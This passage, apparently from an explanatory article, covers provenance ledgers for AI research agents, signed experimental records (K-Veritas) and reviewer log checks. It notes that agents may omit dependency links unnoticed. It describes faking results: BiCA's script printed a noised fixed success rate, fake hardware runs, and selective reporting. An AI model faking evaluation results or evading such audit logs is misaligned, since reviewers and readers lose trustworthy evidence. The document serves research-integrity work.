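The last step prevents a half-finished update, in which the table has the new number but the claim still relies on the old one. In one test, the researchers interrupted an 11-file update at each of its 11 file writes, and the software restored every file each time.

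Commits are of little use without the second and third steps. In a test with 1,000 artificial changes, one version of the ledger checked for inconsistencies but didn't pass changes on to dependent records. It rejected every legitimate update because each one would have left something out of date. The full ledger accepted all the legitimate updates and rejected all the corrupt ones.

The ledger doesn't write the new sentence or choose a new method. It also can't change a claim's meaning, so if "five points" becomes "1.8 points", the agent has to create a new claim and link it to the evidence again.

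### Complete and incomplete links

The largest test of the support sets used 300 artificial projects and 815 events in which lost evidence affected something else. These events invalidated 1,110 claims. The ledger found all of them and didn't wrongly invalidate any others. A version with plain links, which can't record that two results are needed together, found only 228. A reconstruction of the method in EviGraph, another system, found all 1,110 but also invalidated 30% of the still-justified claims that had alternative support.

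The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. The developers' generator created both the projects and the correct answers, and it registered every dependency. A real agent might forget some, so the developers also removed links at random:

| Links removed | Affected claims found | Invalid statements that escaped |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 24.2% |
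| 20% | 71.5% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 80.9% |

The escape rate is higher than the share of missing links because a change often has to pass through several links to reach a sentence. If it passes from a run to the evidence, then to the claim, then to the sentence, and each link has a 5% chance of being missing, the path is broken about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

Links of the wrong type can do even more damage. When the developers recorded all joint evidence as independent support, 57% of the invalid statements went undetected. In the earlier example, E1 would still appear to prove the claim after E2 was lost. Adding 10% false support links let 23% go undetected.

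The ledger also gives no warning when a link is missing. In another test, the developers linked some claims to a decoy source instead of their true evidence, then rejected the true evidence. With 20% of the true links missing, 20% of the claims were out of date, but the ledger reported no errors and an escape rate of zero because it can only calculate that rate from the links it has.

A model could look for the missing links. In *TRACE*, one step proposes pairs of memories in which the later one might invalidate the earlier one, and a second step checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a later conversation about trains does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so they can miss dependencies. An agent using such a method would also have to avoid adding false links, which did a lot of damage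 in the ledger test.

### Thirteen revisions, but no independent agent

The 13 software revisions are more realistic changes. For each one, the developers registered the old result as support for a claim, then replaced it with the new result. Every claim then lost its support until the developers attached the new result, and a marker in the manuscript that named the old result was flagged as stale.

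However, the developers wrote the links themselves, and a fixed program took the place of a research agent. The test therefore shows that the software can process real corrections once someone has registered the right links, but not how often an agent would register them.

A claim that regains support also needs to be checked. If it says that TabPFN gives a class a probability of 70%, attaching the new value of 0.206 should refute the claim rather than restore it. The ledger only follows links between records, so a person or a support check still has to compare the new value with the claim's wording.

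Kumar and colleagues have planned, but not yet run, a study of 50 to 100 complete AutoResearch projects in which outside experts would mark the dependencies without seeing the agent's links. It should show how many links the agent misses and whether experts agree on what depends on what. If the experts don't agree, the share of missing links has no clear meaning.

### The gains in the abstract

The abstract of *AutoResearch* is about something else. It reports improvements in programming, citations and support for claims, while the October version of the paper mostly concerns the ledger. An earlier version does document those gains:

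| Test | AutoResearch | Comparison system |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 88.1% solved | 68.2% |
| MBPP, also short programming problems | 87.4% solved | 69.5% |
| SciCode, 30 scientific programming tasks | 78% solved | 65% |
| Invalid citations | 3.5% | 31% |
| Claims that the cited source supports | 78% | 45% |

In the table, the comparison system for the programming tasks only retried after errors, and the one for the last two rows was an agent that didn't verify citations.

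The citation result is the best supported. Four annotators who were not co-authors labelled 500 citations from each system, and they agreed well. The 3.5% figure must involve some averaging or rounding, since 3.5% of 500 is 17.5 citations, but even if it is slightly off, the difference from 31% is far too large to be chance. The support result is weaker because it comes from a language model given titles and abstracts.

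The current supplement repeats the HumanEval, MBPP and citation figures, but states that the systems did not have matched budgets and that the results are not evidence about the ledger. The team has not reproduced these figures. The earlier version listed the files needed to reproduce its results and advised readers to treat any result without them as descriptive evidence only, but it still marked the identifiers for the exact code and software environment "TBD". The gains are therefore documented but, by the paper's own standard, not yet independently reproducible.

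### Who controls the record

A ledger can keep a paper consistent with its records, but the person who runs the agent may be able to change both. Like many such systems, this one protects its history with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash, or fingerprint, also covers the one before it:

ℓⱼ = Hash(*e*ⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where *e*ⱼ is the *j*th entry and ‖ means that the two are joined together. If someone edits the third entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The ledger detected all 250 partial changes that its developers made to test histories. But nobody outside the project signs the chain, so an author with access to all the files could edit an early entry and recompute every hash after it.

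Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose giving the signing key to an independent service. Their tool, K-Veritas, runs the author's usual command and records what the program prints, which code files it uses, and how busy the processor and graphics card are. It reduces these records to a single hash and sends only that to the service, which signs it, so the data stay on the author's computer. Anyone can later check the report against the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of a result has changed.

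K-Veritas can also record research agents' actions in a signed hash chain. It logs each tool call of a chosen type before the call takes effect, so an agent can't act first and then leave out the entry.

The public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote their October version. One covers the training of a small language model for 2 hours and 23 minutes, with the graphics card running at up to 99% capacity. Another covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds and produced only eight hardware readings. According to its report, these are too few to judge whether the hardware activity fits the computation, though the signature still ties the results to the program's output.

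### The cost of signed results

Authors would only need to add a few words to the command that starts their experiment. Conferences would have more to set up, including a service that stores records, protects its signing keys and undergoes audits. Anyone who stole a key could sign invented results. A single service could also gain too much influence over which results count as legitimate, so Keita and Homan want several independent services, with a non-profit organisation maintaining the standard.

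One proposal is to start with a voluntary badge, then make signed records an expected part of a submission, and finally require them for all experimental papers. The last stage is an estimated three to eight years away. Companies that don't want to reveal their hardware could submit a minimal record with the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. That would make the rule easier to accept, but it would remove the hardware readings, which are the main evidence that a substantial computation took place.

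### A genuine record of a bad experiment

BiCA's evaluation script, which added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, could get a valid signature because it did run and print the number. The signature wouldn't show that anything was wrong, though the code preserved in the record would help an auditor who read it.

Hardware readings can expose a script that supposedly trains for hours but finishes in a second. They are less useful against someone who trains an unrelated model for two hours and then prints an invented accuracy. Keita and Homan argue that such a person is doing most of the work of real research. This seems too optimistic, because faking a result this way takes computing time but not an idea that works. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that a modified operating system could feed false readings to the tool.

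An author can also run an experiment 20 times and report only the best result. K-Veritas makes this harder to hide by recording how many runs the author started with it, including failed ones, but it can't count runs made without it. A signature also doesn't fix a badly designed experiment, such as one whose test set overlaps with the training data.

Under a simpler proposal from 2026, authors would submit logs of their main experiments, and a conference reviewer would check whether the logs fit the paper and give them a formal rating. At a second level, authors would also submit the model's individual predictions and the evaluation script, and the reviewer would recalculate the reported score. Its proponents estimate that this would usually take less than an hour per paper, not counting computing time, and suggest assigning one reviewer to it.

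This would need no signing service, and it could catch some faults that a signature can't. BiCA, for example, would have had no per-episode results to submit for the 85.5%, because the script never used any. But authors would still control the logs and predictions, and a language model can help them forge both. The two proposals could be combined, with a signature to show that the predictions came from a recorded run and a reviewer to recalculate the score.

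Neither would keep a claim up to date. If a bug fix changes the 87.3% to 84.1%, the signature on the old record remains valid, because the old run did produce 87.3%. Someone still has to link the new run to the old one and find the sentences that rely on the old one.
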